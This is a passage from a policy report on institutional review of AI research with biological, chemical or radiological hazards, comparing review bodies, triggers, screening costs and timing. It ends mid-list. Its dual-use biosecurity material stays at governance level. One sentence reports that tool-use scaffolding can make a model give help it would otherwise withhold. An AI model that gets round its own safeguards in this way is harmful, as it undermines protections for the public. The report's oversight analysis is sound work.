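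AI policy has the same gap. The national strategies treat AI mainly as a digital technology that should promote growth and respect fairness and privacy. Nigeria's 2024 strategy, for example, has no provisions on dual-use computational biology. Data protection laws in six of the countries protect personal information but do not distinguish biological sequence data from other digital information. A national biosafety authority or environment ministry usually oversees biosafety, while a digital ministry oversees AI, so a project that combines the two can end up overseen by neither.

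Most of these biosafety rules are statutes, which shows that a gap can exist even where oversight does not depend on research funding. Masisi and colleagues attribute the gap largely to history, since most of the oversight systems predate the routine use of AI in biology. This evidence favours the material trigger as an explanation, but the countries are not independent cases. Many of their laws share a starting point because they implement the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on living modified organisms.

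Masisi and colleagues propose that biosafety and ethics committees add a question to their existing application forms about whether the investigators used AI for experimental design, sequence optimisation or prediction. Work that combined regulated pathogens with advanced design tools would get a closer review, and low-risk work would proceed with little extra burden. This change would be easy to make because it falls within the committees' current mandates. But it would miss a good deal of research, because a group that only trains a model and plans no laboratory work may never fill in the form.

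The European Union regulates AI directly, and its gap comes from exemptions rather than from a missing statute or a material trigger. Its AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems or models, or their outputs, if they are developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A European university could train a model to design viral proteins, use it only for its own research, and have no duties under the Act. The legislators explained in the preamble that the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research, so the EU exemption is more clearly a deliberate choice than the American clause.

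The exemption ends when a model no longer serves research alone, for example when a university's spin-off company sells access to it. Developers that place the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Act's preamble lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among them. But a specialised biological model may be too narrow to count as general-purpose. One proposal in Masisi and colleagues' review would treat AI systems for biological design as high-risk under the Act and require a risk assessment before deployment. That change would not cover a model that a university built and kept for its own scientists unless legislators also narrowed the research exemption.

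## Setting up a body to review AI research

Because there is no federal rule to follow, a university that wants to review AI research for hazards has to design the reviewing body itself. It must decide who sits on the body, what makes the body's decisions binding, and when in a project the review takes place.

Five designs are available. Authority in the table means whatever allows the body to stop or change a project.

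| Design | Source of authority | Expertise it tends to lack | Whom it cannot reach | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBC or IRE with wider duties | University policy; federal funding conditions cover only the laboratory work | Machine learning, and often toxicology and radiation | Companies and other institutions | Members judge colleagues, and the university gains from grants and publications |
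| Separate university panel | University policy, or an agreement with an internal funder | Biosecurity, unless the university recruits for it | Under a funding agreement, groups that do not need that funder's money | As above; the panel also depends on the funder's goodwill |
| Review by the funder | Grant terms | Specialist reviewers of its own | Anyone who can do without the grant | The funder wants its programme to succeed, and applicants gain by playing down risks |
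| Company process with outside assessors | The company's management and board, and in places the law | Views from outside the company, unless assessors supply them | Other developers, and people who modify weights already released | Revenue and release dates; the company may choose and pay the assessors |
| National body | Statute, or conditions on public funding | Knowledge of local staff and facilities | Research abroad and, without a statute, private research | Political pressure, and ties to the agencies that fund the work |

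### Widening an existing committee

The IRE is a better starting point than the IBC because it already deals with misuse, and some universities have one. At the University of Notre Dame, for example, the IRE must review potential dangerous gain-of-function research, according to the university's *Life Sciences Research* page.

A university can extend its IRE to AI projects through its own policy. The committee would then need at least one person who has trained AI models, as well as the life scientists whom federal rules require. For chemical or radiological projects, it would also need a toxicologist or a radiation specialist, and the university may be able to borrow one from its chemical safety staff or radiation safety committee. These specialists could attend just the reviews that need them.

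Under the U.S. government policy of July 2026, the IRE prepares the risk-benefit analysis together with the investigator. This part of the policy is a poor model for AI review, because people who have helped to write an analysis may find it hard to reject. A university could instead ask one member to help the applicant and keep that member out of the decision. The policy also suggests non-disclosure agreements for reviewers who see sensitive information. These are worth adopting, since an AI application may describe exactly what makes a model dangerous.

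*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) proposes three supports for local committees: standard dual-use questions on existing application forms, compulsory training for members and investigators, and a national advisory panel that committees can consult on difficult cases. Zhang bases the case for stronger local oversight on agreement among official frameworks, not on trials of committees that adopted such measures.

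Widening a committee also costs money. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, cite 2023 accreditation figures that put an IRB's annual budget between about $295,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the number of studies and staff. They found no comparable figures for IBCs, although anecdotal evidence suggests similar costs. An AI review would handle far fewer projects than a busy IRB, but a university that adds this work without more staff may weaken the committee's original reviews as well.

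### A separate panel at Stanford

Stanford University created a panel, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), partly because its IRB could not do this kind of review. Under federal rules, IRBs should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, and many IRBs decline to review AI projects that do not directly involve human participants. The panel reviewed 41 grant proposals in its first year (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues 2021, *ESR*).

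The panel had leverage because an AI institute at Stanford agreed to withhold its grants until applicants had completed the review. The institute first judged scientific merit and sent the panel only the proposals it wanted to fund. It also kept the final decision on funding.

Applicants wrote a statement of a page or more on the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They also had to explain how the project's design would address those risks. The panel added this requirement because early applicants had named risks and then argued that those risks were unlikely.

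At least two panel members read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. They scored their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. Applicants received the comments without the scores or the reviewers' names. The chairs handled all later exchanges, so that panel members did not have to argue openly with colleagues.

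The panel asked for a response on all six large grants and on 10 of the 35 smaller ones. It eventually supported every proposal. On 26 of the smaller projects, panel members raised an issue that the applicants had missed.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. But in interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change, although six more expected the review to shape their work later. One said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and some researchers had applied partly because the grant included an ethics review. The results are therefore stronger evidence that researchers will tolerate a review tied to funding than that such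 a review makes projects safer.

There is even less evidence on dangerous materials. Dual use came up often, in 10 of the applicants' statements and eight of the panel's responses, but the examples concerned surveillance and similar abuses. The panel drew on nine departments, including medicine and computer science, but its listed interests did not include biosecurity, toxicology or radiation.

One such panel reviewed a project to develop AI that analyses satellite and aerial images. The team acknowledged that authoritarian states could use its models for mass surveillance, but argued that those states could already build their own and promised to work only on sustainability. Panel members objected that naming a possible misuse does not prevent it, and that the team was assuming malicious users would prefer other datasets. The panel then approved the project without asking the team to respond.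 If a hazard panel accepted the same argument about a toxicity model, it would be relying on the applicant's own judgement of uplift, which is the question it most needs to examine for itself.

*Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, 2024) draws on five years of requiring the Stanford panel's review for the institute's grants. Researchers have also asked for reviews that no grant required, according to The Stanford Daily, the university's student newspaper. But a group with its own money and computers can still avoid the panel. A university could close much of that gap by also requiring review for access to its large computing clusters.

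### Why review at publication comes too late

A conference can review researchers wherever they work and whoever pays them, but it sees their work only at the end. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has run an ethics review since 2020. In 2021, technical reviewers could tick a box to send a paper to a separate group of 105 ethics reviewers. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight on conditions, all of which the authors met. The organisers intended the process to educate authors rather than police them.

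The weak point was deciding which papers to flag for ethics review. NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees that year. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the reviewers were not flagging at random, but whether a paper got an ethics review still depended heavily on who read it. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the report on that experiment, attributes the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found more papers that reviewers should have flagged, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

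The ethics reviewers also disagreed. For 61% of the papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer found no ethical issue, and for 42% of those papers the other reviewer found one.

The process grew but produced few refusals. Reviewers flagged 474 papers in 2022 and 502 in 2023, by which time the conference had 396 ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2023). In 2022 the conference confirmed ethical issues in 31 submissions, four of which had issues serious enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance (NeurIPS, 2022). The form had boxes for issues including bias, privacy, legal compliance and inappropriate applications, but none specifically for biological, chemical or radiological hazards.

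Evidence on whether flags change research comes from another conference, ICLR, which publishes its reviews. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) traced flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn from ICLR, and found 446 that were later resubmitted or published elsewhere. Of these, 217 had no changes related to the concern, and another 153 had mainly changed how they described the work. Only 76, or 17%, had new methods or procedures that addressed the concern, such as a safety evaluation or restricted access to data.

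That figure could understate the effect of ethics review, because the study could not count authors who dropped a project after a flag. It could also overstate the effect, because some authors may have changed their methods for other reasons. The researchers then read 25 complete review histories and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the paper's next version. Only three of the 25 authors they invited agreed to an interview, too few to show what most researchers think.

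By the time a paper reaches a conference, its authors have usually collected the data and run most of the experiments. Nishi and colleagues recommend an earlier ethics review and want authors to disclose previous flags when they resubmit a paper. A university panel could adopt the second idea with almost no extra work by asking applicants whether any other body has reviewed, restricted or refused the project.

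### Review by funders, before development

Funders can act earlier than conferences. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (June 2026), Hanke, Rath and colleagues propose reviewing biological AI models before development, and they regard the funding stage as a good point of control.

They argue that the developers of a general-purpose language model may not know what it will be able to do, but many biological models have a specific purpose from the start. EVEScape, for example, was built to predict which mutations help a virus evade immunity, so a reviewer could have recognised its dual-use potential from the proposal.

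The researchers also argue that review is feasible because most developers of biological models are academics, who are used to asking for approval before laboratory work and depend on grants. They are less likely than a large company to have the money to add elaborate safeguards after training, so they gain more from learning early what a reviewer will expect. Few add safeguards on their own. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5% had any protection against misuse.

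Academics develop most models, which makes the proposal workable for most of them, but not necessarily for the most dangerous ones. A few models from well-funded organisations could matter more than hundreds from small laboratories. Hanke and colleagues name the Arc Institute and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub as major developers that should test such a review, and neither is a university. A university group may also be able to train a small model without a dedicated grant. The funder would then have no such grant to withhold, so the university would have to act.

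The proposed review has five components:

1. **Review trigger.** The developers check whether the model needs a review, based on the capabilities they expect it to have and the sensitivity of its training data.
2. **Risk review.** Reviewers consider how many capabilities of concern the model is likely to have, how severe they are, and how many pathogens they would apply to. They also ask whether the model would surpass those already public, whether the developers alone hold the sensitive data, and how openly they plan to release the model.
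3. **Benefit review.** The developers identify a near-term use in public health, say when they expect it, and explain what would have to happen first. Reviewers consider whether a less risky approach could bring similar benefits.
4. **Integration.** Reviewers combine the risk and benefit scores into one assessment, together with considerations that the scores do not capture.
5. **Proportionate mitigation.** Reviewers recommend safeguards that match the risk, such as leaving some data out of training or limiting access to the finished model. As a last resort, they can recommend that nobody build it.

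Reviewers can also make safeguards depend on later tests. Before training, a developer might promise to offer only managed access if the finished model performs above an agreed level on a dangerous task. This is useful because nobody can be sure at the proposal stage what a model will do.

Hanke and colleagues provide no numerical scoring system or decision thresholds, and they call for trials on real and hypothetical projects before the review becomes compulsory. They suggest having at least two reviewers assess each case independently and recording decisions in an anonymised register, so that panels can compare judgements. They also acknowledge that few people understand all three of AI, biosecurity and national security. Slow or inconsistent reviews could push development towards places with weaker oversight.

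Conflicts of interest remain, because a university would normally rely on the principal investigator to report that a project needs review, and an investigator who expects this to take time or jeopardize future funding may keep quiet. A funder can provide a second check by reading the proposal itself, but it may have nobody able to spot the problem. Some funders have joined the International Bio Funders Compact, whose members agree to review biosafety and biosecurity before they award money, but the compact's recent guidance did not yet cover computational work.

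### A national body

Universities and funders cannot impose review on a company that wants nothing from them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* proposes that Congress extend federal dual-use oversight to in silico research and to the private sector. It also recommends standards for evaluating models and a process for deciding which sensitive biological datasets need managed access. The Department of Commerce and the federal funding agencies would play the main roles.

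This proposal would reach further than the one from Hanke and colleagues, which could begin immediately with any willing funder, but it gives less detail about what reviewers would do. The two could be combined, with a statute providing the authority and Hanke and colleagues' five components providing the procedure. Both proposals came from the same center, so they are not independent endorsements. Both also concentrate on pathogens that could cause a pandemic or mass casualties worldwide, so a body that also covers toxic chemicals and radioactive material would need further criteria.

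The United States already has a national panel that reviews some dual-use laboratory work, but an earlier panel had a discouraging record. It reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). The 2024 policy still let agencies such as NIH decide which of the experiments they funded would face the tougher review. Even a panel of excellent scientists cannot correct for this, because it never sees the projects that the funder chooses not to refer. Reason also reports that creating an independent body outside the funding department would require an act of Congress.

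Zhang prefers to establish national oversight in law so that it outlasts a change of government, but concedes that little evidence compares the effects of different legal bases. Zhang's advisory panel seems more practical than a national body that reviews every project. Local committees would still see the applications first and know the people involved, while the panel would supply the rare expertise they lack.

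### Company frameworks and outside checks

A company owns its computers and controls its unreleased weights, so its internal reviewers can intervene at any stage. The largest AI developers base their reviews on thresholds, which are levels of capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for biological and chemical capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could give meaningful help to people with basic training who want to create a known threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones. An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

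Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones.

These frameworks serve some of the functions of a biosafety committee. Their thresholds resemble risk categories, and their safeguards resemble containment conditions. But the company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether the model has crossed one, and can rewrite the framework. The people who make the final decision are also responsible for revenue and release dates. Outside assessors can reduce this conflict of interest if they have enough access and time, but much less so if the company chooses the questions and can keep the findings private.

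Public rules can provide some of that independence. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to write a risk framework, assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and report to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The AI Office can therefore see the company's reasoning, but the Code does not set up a committee that approves each project before training.

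Illinois SB 315 relies on audits. An auditor can establish whether a company followed its own procedures, so outsiders don't have to take the company's word for it. An audit is less useful if the procedures are too weak, unless the auditor has the mandate and scientific expertise to say so.

### How a review body fails

The most familiar way for a review body to fail is to approve projects without scrutinizing them, but a high approval rate does not prove that this has happened. Stanford's panel supported all 41 proposals after sending 16 of them back for a response. A better measure is the share of projects whose data, methods or release plans changed between application and approval. The body should calculate this share from the project documents, because researchers may overstate the review's effect. At Stanford, many more researchers said the review had influenced their design than could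 name a concrete change.

Suppose a panel approves all 30 applications in its first year. If 12 applicants removed sensitive data or restricted access during review, the panel is probably doing something useful. If all 30 were approved unchanged, the projects may have been unusually safe, or the members may not have read them closely. One way to find out is to submit a fictitious application with a serious flaw and see whether anyone objects.

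The panel can also give some applications to two groups of reviewers who do not confer, as NeurIPS did. If the groups often reach different decisions, the criteria are too vague or the reviewers lack the knowledge to apply them. To find projects that researchers never submitted for review, staff can search the university's papers and public code for relevant terms.

Missing expertise is harder for a committee to notice in itself, because people who do not understand a model may not know what they have overlooked. The conditions it sets for approval may reveal the gap. A committee that asks an AI team about locked freezers and protective clothing, but not about who can download the weights, is applying what it knows from laboratories. Applicants also take poorly matched reviewers less seriously, so Nishi and colleagues recommend assigning reviewers by field. An outside specialist could examine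 a sample of decisions each year and report to someone other than the committee's chair.

Sponsor pressure may never appear in a panel's minutes, because members know which companies pay for the university's laboratories and may soften a decision without being asked. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) examined articles in *Nature* and *Science* and found that 10 of 17 position papers on the social or ethical effects of AI had at least one author with past or present financial ties to a large technology company. This suggests that a panel may struggle to find experts without such ties, though the ties do not prove bias. Members should declare any ties and stay out of decisions that affect the sponsor. The university should also record every case in which a senior official overrules the panel or presses it to hurry, and check whether these cases involve the same few sponsors.

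Outsiders cannot judge any of this unless the panel publishes some information about its work. NeurIPS does not publicly label the papers that reviewers flag, and only authors whose papers are accepted may choose to make the ethics reviews public, according to Chen and Hyland, who co-chaired its ethics review in 2025. A hazard panel has stronger reasons for secrecy, since its files may show which projects are dangerous and why. It can still publish how many applications it received, changed and refused, and how long its reviews took.

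### Committees' own use of AI

Reviewers with too many applications may turn to AI for help. In January 2026, Hosseini and colleagues called for guidelines on using AI to prepare and review applications to IRBs, IBCs and animal-care committees. They found little guidance from governments, professional bodies or universities, and argued that a person must always make the final decision.

The tools they describe have a mixed record. A preliminary review of 42 AI applications for IRB work found that only four were trained specifically for it. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh used general-purpose models to look for common errors in animal-research proposals before human experts reviewed them. The models' precision, the share of reported errors that were real, averaged 80% or more. But the models had trouble with tables, including those that classified drugs and chemicals, which is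 a serious weakness in a tool for hazard review.

Hosseini and colleagues think AI could help biosafety committees find similar past cases, so that decisions are more consistent, and compare a proposed genetic modification with the published literature. They do not think it can represent local residents, or judge whether a particular team and building are suitable for an experiment, since a plan that is safe at one institution may be unsafe at another. They suggest that the rules should say explicitly that an AI system cannot vote or count towards a quorum.

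Hosseini and colleagues see more promise in using AI after the human review, to look for issues that members overlooked, than before it. An AI-written summary can influence members before they have read the application, and members who rely on such summaries may gradually lose the skill of reviewing. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that an application and its review could share blind spots if both came from models made by one company. This risk is acute for a panel that reviews AI research, because the model under review may be closely related to the one that assists the panel.

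Guidelines would need to cover applicants as well. An investigator who lets a model write the risk section may submit a fluent account of hazards that nobody on the team has thought through. Disclosing the use of a model does not solve this, because the application is supposed to show that the researchers understand the risks. A panel can test that understanding by asking the investigator to explain the main hazards in person, without notes.

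Confidentiality may determine which tools a panel can use. Hosseini and colleagues worry that a commercial service could store an application, train future models on it or expose it to unauthorised people. The danger is greater for hazard reviews because the file may contain the information the panel is trying to protect. Running the system on the university's own secure computers reduces this risk, but staff and maintenance costs can cancel out the savings, and logs or cached copies can still leak.

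## Deciding which projects need review

A review body cannot examine every AI project at a university, and most projects would not justify the time. It needs a trigger, a rule for choosing which projects to review. A trigger that is too narrow misses dangerous projects, while one that is too broad delays harmless work and overloads the reviewers.

### Possible triggers

Subject area is the simplest trigger for review. A university could send every AI project in virology or toxicology to its panel, and an administrator could apply the rule from the project's title. But the rule would catch plenty of harmless work, such as models that forecast flu-season hospital admissions. It would also miss tools that researchers built for other purposes. For example, a tool for improving proteins may come from a group that has never worked on disease. Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*,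 point out that few AI tools produce the kind of result that dual-use policies usually cover, while many more could in theory help someone engineer a pathogen.

A list of named pathogens is a stricter version of the same idea. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) accept that such lists are easy to follow and help control access to whole organisms. But they advise against using lists to evaluate AI models, because biologists increasingly work with parts of organisms and because a list can falsely reassure people about anything not on it.

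Training data is a more precise trigger. Researchers know which datasets they plan to use before they start, and a reviewer can check later which ones they used. However, this trigger would miss groups that use an existing model without training it. The panel also cannot assume that the model's developers have assessed the hazard, because Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of the models it covers.

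Governments have tried using computing power to decide which AI models need scrutiny. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if the training took more than 10²³ computing operations. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Computing power is easy to measure, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* leaves open whether it is a good guide to a biological tool's capability or risk. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, a presentation from the research organisation RAND Europe, notes that many such tools need only modest computing resources and open data. A computing threshold could therefore miss a small model trained on dangerous data but include a large, harmless model of soil bacteria.

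Intended capability is the criterion closest to the harm, and applicants often state it in grant proposals. But this criterion relies on their judgement and candour, and it misses abilities that nobody planned. Missing unplanned abilities is a particular problem with foundation models, which are large general models that users adapt to many tasks.

The degree of autonomy is how much a system does without a person's approval. Considering it brings into review projects that train no models but connect several published tools through an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with other software. Zakaria warns that such connections could make biological tools easier to misuse. Autonomy by itself is a poor trigger for review because an agent that books microscope time may be highly autonomous but harmless. Reviewers could narrow the trigger by using the focus of *Frontier AI Agents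 and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum. The brief concentrates on tools that contribute materially to biological design, engineering, optimisation or experimental planning, and largely sets aside those used for benign classification or quality control.

Whether a team plans to release a model's weights matters because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. But a private model can leak, a team can change its release plan after approval, and the plan has little to do with the model's capabilities. Release plans are therefore more useful for deciding how thorough a review should be than for deciding whether to hold one.

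Capability and training data are therefore the best main triggers for review, and autonomy is a useful addition for projects that build on existing models. Computing power adds little at a university.

### Criteria for biological models

Hanke and colleagues would review a biological model that meets either of two criteria:

- The developers can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern.
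- The developers plan to train it on sensitive biological data.

Under the capability criterion, developers should assume that their project will succeed. A group building a model to predict which animal viruses could infect people cannot avoid review by saying that the model might not work. The 2024 federal policy asked laboratory scientists to judge their experiments in the same way. Most capabilities of concern would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, but others would help them get around a safeguard, such as suppliers' checks on DNA orders. A foundation model has no single purpose, so its developers have to consider each capability.

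The data criterion uses the Biosecurity Data Levels, a proposed scale that rates datasets from 0 to 4 by how much they could contribute to dangerous capabilities. Any training data at level 1 or above would trigger a review. The reasoning is that models generally perform worse on tasks far from their training data. For example, when developers left virus sequences out of training, their models did worse on tasks involving viruses.

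Hanke and colleagues argue that the data criterion requires less subjective judgement than forecasting capability. That will be true only once someone has assigned levels to the datasets researchers use. Until then, a university would have to classify many datasets itself, and Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that experts still have to define the levels in more detail.

Each criterion catches some projects that the other misses. Suppose a group trains a general protein model and includes data on human viruses only for completeness. The group has no dangerous aim and might see no capability of concern, but the data would probably trigger a review. Another group might design a model to predict how a virus escapes immunity, using data that nobody has classified. The model's purpose would then be enough to trigger a review.

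Both criteria are for people who develop biological models. They do not cover a group that uses a finished model to design something, and they were not written for toxic chemicals or radioactive material.

For the capability criterion, Pannu and colleagues adapted a list of capabilities from the 2024 federal policy. Category 1 of the list covers most of the outcomes that the July 2026 policy restricts. An AI capability falls into this category if it could help someone make a pathogen more harmful, more stable or easier to spread, change the hosts it affects, help it escape detection, treatment or existing immunity, or make a population more susceptible. The category also includes capabilities that could help someone make a toxin more toxic or produce a new one.

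Category 2 covers capabilities that could make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade immunity in people. It also covers help with making, acquiring, using or transferring such a pathogen, or with recreating an eradicated one. Pannu and colleagues would test for Category 2 capabilities first, because a pathogen that spreads can harm far more people than a toxin that does not.

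The examples are meant as illustrations, and some do not involve a model. They include methods that rapidly produce data on transmissibility, because someone could use the data to train a model. A panel that asks only about models would miss a laboratory that collects such data for another group.

Much of the list describes abilities that may emerge but that researchers have not demonstrated. A panel that waited for proof of a capability would rarely review anything in time. In May 2025, Pannu and colleagues considered only one example, generating virus variants that evade immunity, to be fully realised and scientifically validated. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, found no published study in which scientists had validated a novel AI-designed human pathogen in the laboratory, although AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria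 have worked.

### How many models might qualify

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced the best available count in their *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. According to Chan and colleagues, the survey found 1,107 tools in 76 countries. Zakaria gives the total as 1,131, but the ratings in both accounts cover the same number of tools.

The researchers sorted the tools into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They then selected 57 of the most capable tools for detailed assessment. In rating each one, they considered what it could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

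| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: high priority for reducing risk | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: needs case-by-case assessment | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the 23% figure, which is easy to misread because it applies only to the 57 tools that the researchers chose for being advanced. If every other tool were harmless, the red tools would make up about 1.2% of the 1,107. The true share could be higher, since nobody assessed the others in the same depth.

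Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source, and 47 of all 57 tools had at least one open component. The survey found no correlation between a tool's accessibility and its capabilities for misuse. A trigger based on release alone would therefore have flagged most of the advanced tools without separating the dangerous ones from the rest.

Developers released almost as many biological AI tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Even so, most universities would probably see only a few new ones a year, and fewer still would deserve a red rating. The larger task is to find those few among all the other AI projects.

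RAND advises developers and funders to use the index before development as well as before deployment. The index may need some adaptation for the earlier use, because its scoring was designed for finished tools. Hanke and colleagues note that its use on proposals has not been explored.

### The arithmetic of screening

When dangerous projects are rare, even an accurate questionnaire produces mostly false alarms. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

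Suppose a university has 1,000 AI projects, 10 of which are of concern. Every team fills in a short questionnaire, which flags 90% of the projects of concern and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

The questionnaire flags 9 of the 10 projects of concern, but it also flags about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 59 flagged projects, or about 15%, are of concern. The questionnaire classifies 95% of projects correctly, yet most of its flags are wrong because harmless projects far outnumber those of concern.

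If a full review takes 20 hours of the members' time, 59 reviews would take 1,180 hours. After dozens of false alarms, the members may also read less carefully.

The university could add a short screen by an expert in the field, who would spend half an hour on each flagged project, read the research plan and be able to ask the team questions. Suppose the expert sends on 90% of the flagged projects that are of concern and clears 80% of the others.

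| | Full reviews | Projects of concern among them | Share of concern | Projects of concern missed | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 59 | 9 | 15% | 1 | 1,180 |
| Questionnaire and expert screen | 18 | 8 | 45% | 2 | 390 |

The second screen saves about two-thirds of the time but misses one more project of concern. A missed project could do far more harm than a few unnecessary reviews, so the university might tell the expert to clear only the obvious cases. If the expert then kept 98% of the projects of concern and cleared 60% of the others, about 29 projects would go to full review, including nearly all of the 9 of concern. The total would be around 600 hours, half of what the questionnaire alone would require.

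These results assume that the expert makes different mistakes from the questionnaire. An expert who sees only the team's answers will probably repeat any error in them, so the screen should use the research plan itself.

They also depend heavily on how rare the dangerous projects are. If only one of the 1,000 projects were of concern, the questionnaire would still produce about 50 false flags, and fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. A university could go a year without a correct flag even if its questionnaire worked as intended.

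Random checks are a poor way to find what the questionnaire missed. In the example, about 941 projects receive no flag, and one of them is of concern. A random sample of 50 would have roughly a 5% chance of including it. Staff would do better to check groups that hold sensitive data or have worked on related hazards before.

RAND is developing a similar two-stage process for tools that are already public. Its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a plan for software to screen the tools first and help choose which ones experts review. Developers would also get a calculator for assessing their own models, though RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate. A panel should likewise treat a low score from such a calculator only as something for the expert to consider.

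### When to hold the review

Reviewers could act before training, before release, or only when laboratory work begins. US policy mostly takes the last approach, and many virologists share its assumptions.

Walsh and Gronvall interviewed 21 people between May and July 2024 and analysed 20 of the interviews, 19 of them with academic virologists. Almost all interviewees opposed a fixed list of computational experiments that nobody should conduct. Some reasoned that the meaningful risk comes from physical experiments, which biosafety and biosecurity rules already cover. When the interviewers asked what would show that a model could design a novel pathogen, most wanted laboratory evidence, and nobody suggested that computational results alone would be enough. Some also asked why anyone planning harm would need AI when dangerous biological options already exist.

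Walsh and Gronvall warn that poorly designed controls could limit the benefits of AI without meaningfully reducing biological risk. A rule based only on theoretical misuse could delay a protein tool intended for new medicines, even if nobody had shown that the tool would work on a pathogen. Many of the virologists worried about politics in science, often because they felt that fear during the COVID-19 pandemic had led to calls for overly broad restrictions on their work. Some also pointed out that many AI models are opaque, which makes it hard to say what a model can reasonably be expected to do.

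The warning is a good argument against broad triggers, such as a rule covering all AI research in virology, but it is less persuasive against selective ones. Hanke and colleagues expect their criteria to apply to only a small fraction of biological models, and they too want to avoid delaying the rest. Opacity is also less of an obstacle when developers are deliberately trying to build the capability in question.

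Requiring laboratory proof is itself a problem because someone might have to make a suspected pathogen to find out whether the model's design works. The virologists saw significant risks and little benefit in doing this just to evaluate a tool. Pannu and colleagues want tests that use safer substitutes, but these have yet to be developed.

A review at the laboratory stage also covers only people who apply for approval. Someone who downloads a model to cause harm will not apply to a biosafety committee. The review may prevent an accident in the original group's laboratory, but it cannot stop misuse elsewhere.

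The interviews are limited evidence about what virologists think now. The researchers approached 84 people, and most did not reply. Few of those who took part used AI routinely in their research, and many expected their views to change. The interviews also predate the laboratory tests of AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria. But Chan and colleagues give some support to the virologists' emphasis on physical work, concluding that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and that practical skill and laboratory execution remain substantial barriers. Laboratory review is therefore worth keeping, even though it comes too late to control a model that is already public.

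Pannu and colleagues favour evaluating models before release. Reviewers can then measure what a trained model does instead of predicting it, but the team can no longer leave out sensitive data without restarting training.

Hanke and colleagues argue for review before training partly for this reason. They still want later tests, so their paper complements the one by Pannu and colleagues, which four of the five also worked on. Early reviewers can't be certain what a model will be able to do, so they will sometimes restrict one that turns out to be harmless or approve one that turns out to be more capable than anyone expected.

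*Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends safeguards at several steps so that they address threats with and without AI. For a university, this could mean a short review before training, tests before release and the usual committee approval for laboratory work. If the university can add only one review, it should do so before training, when the team can still easily change its data, purpose and release plan. For projects that use an existing model, the review should take place before the first run.

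### Reopening a review

An approval can become outdated even if the team follows every condition. The most obvious cause is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect people from its training data. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later fine-tuned the model on data from such viruses, and that it then showed a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

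New tools can change what an AI system can do without further training. According to Chan and colleagues, software that lets a model plan and use other programs can make the model more capable than it is alone, and can even enable help it would otherwise withhold. A panel that approved a model for answering questions has not assessed what that model can do when it runs design software.

The approval should therefore record the version of the model, the datasets, the connected tools, the users and the release plan. The team should notify the panel before it:

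- trains or fine-tunes the model on hazard-related data that the application did not mention;
- replaces the underlying model, including when a supplier retires the old version;
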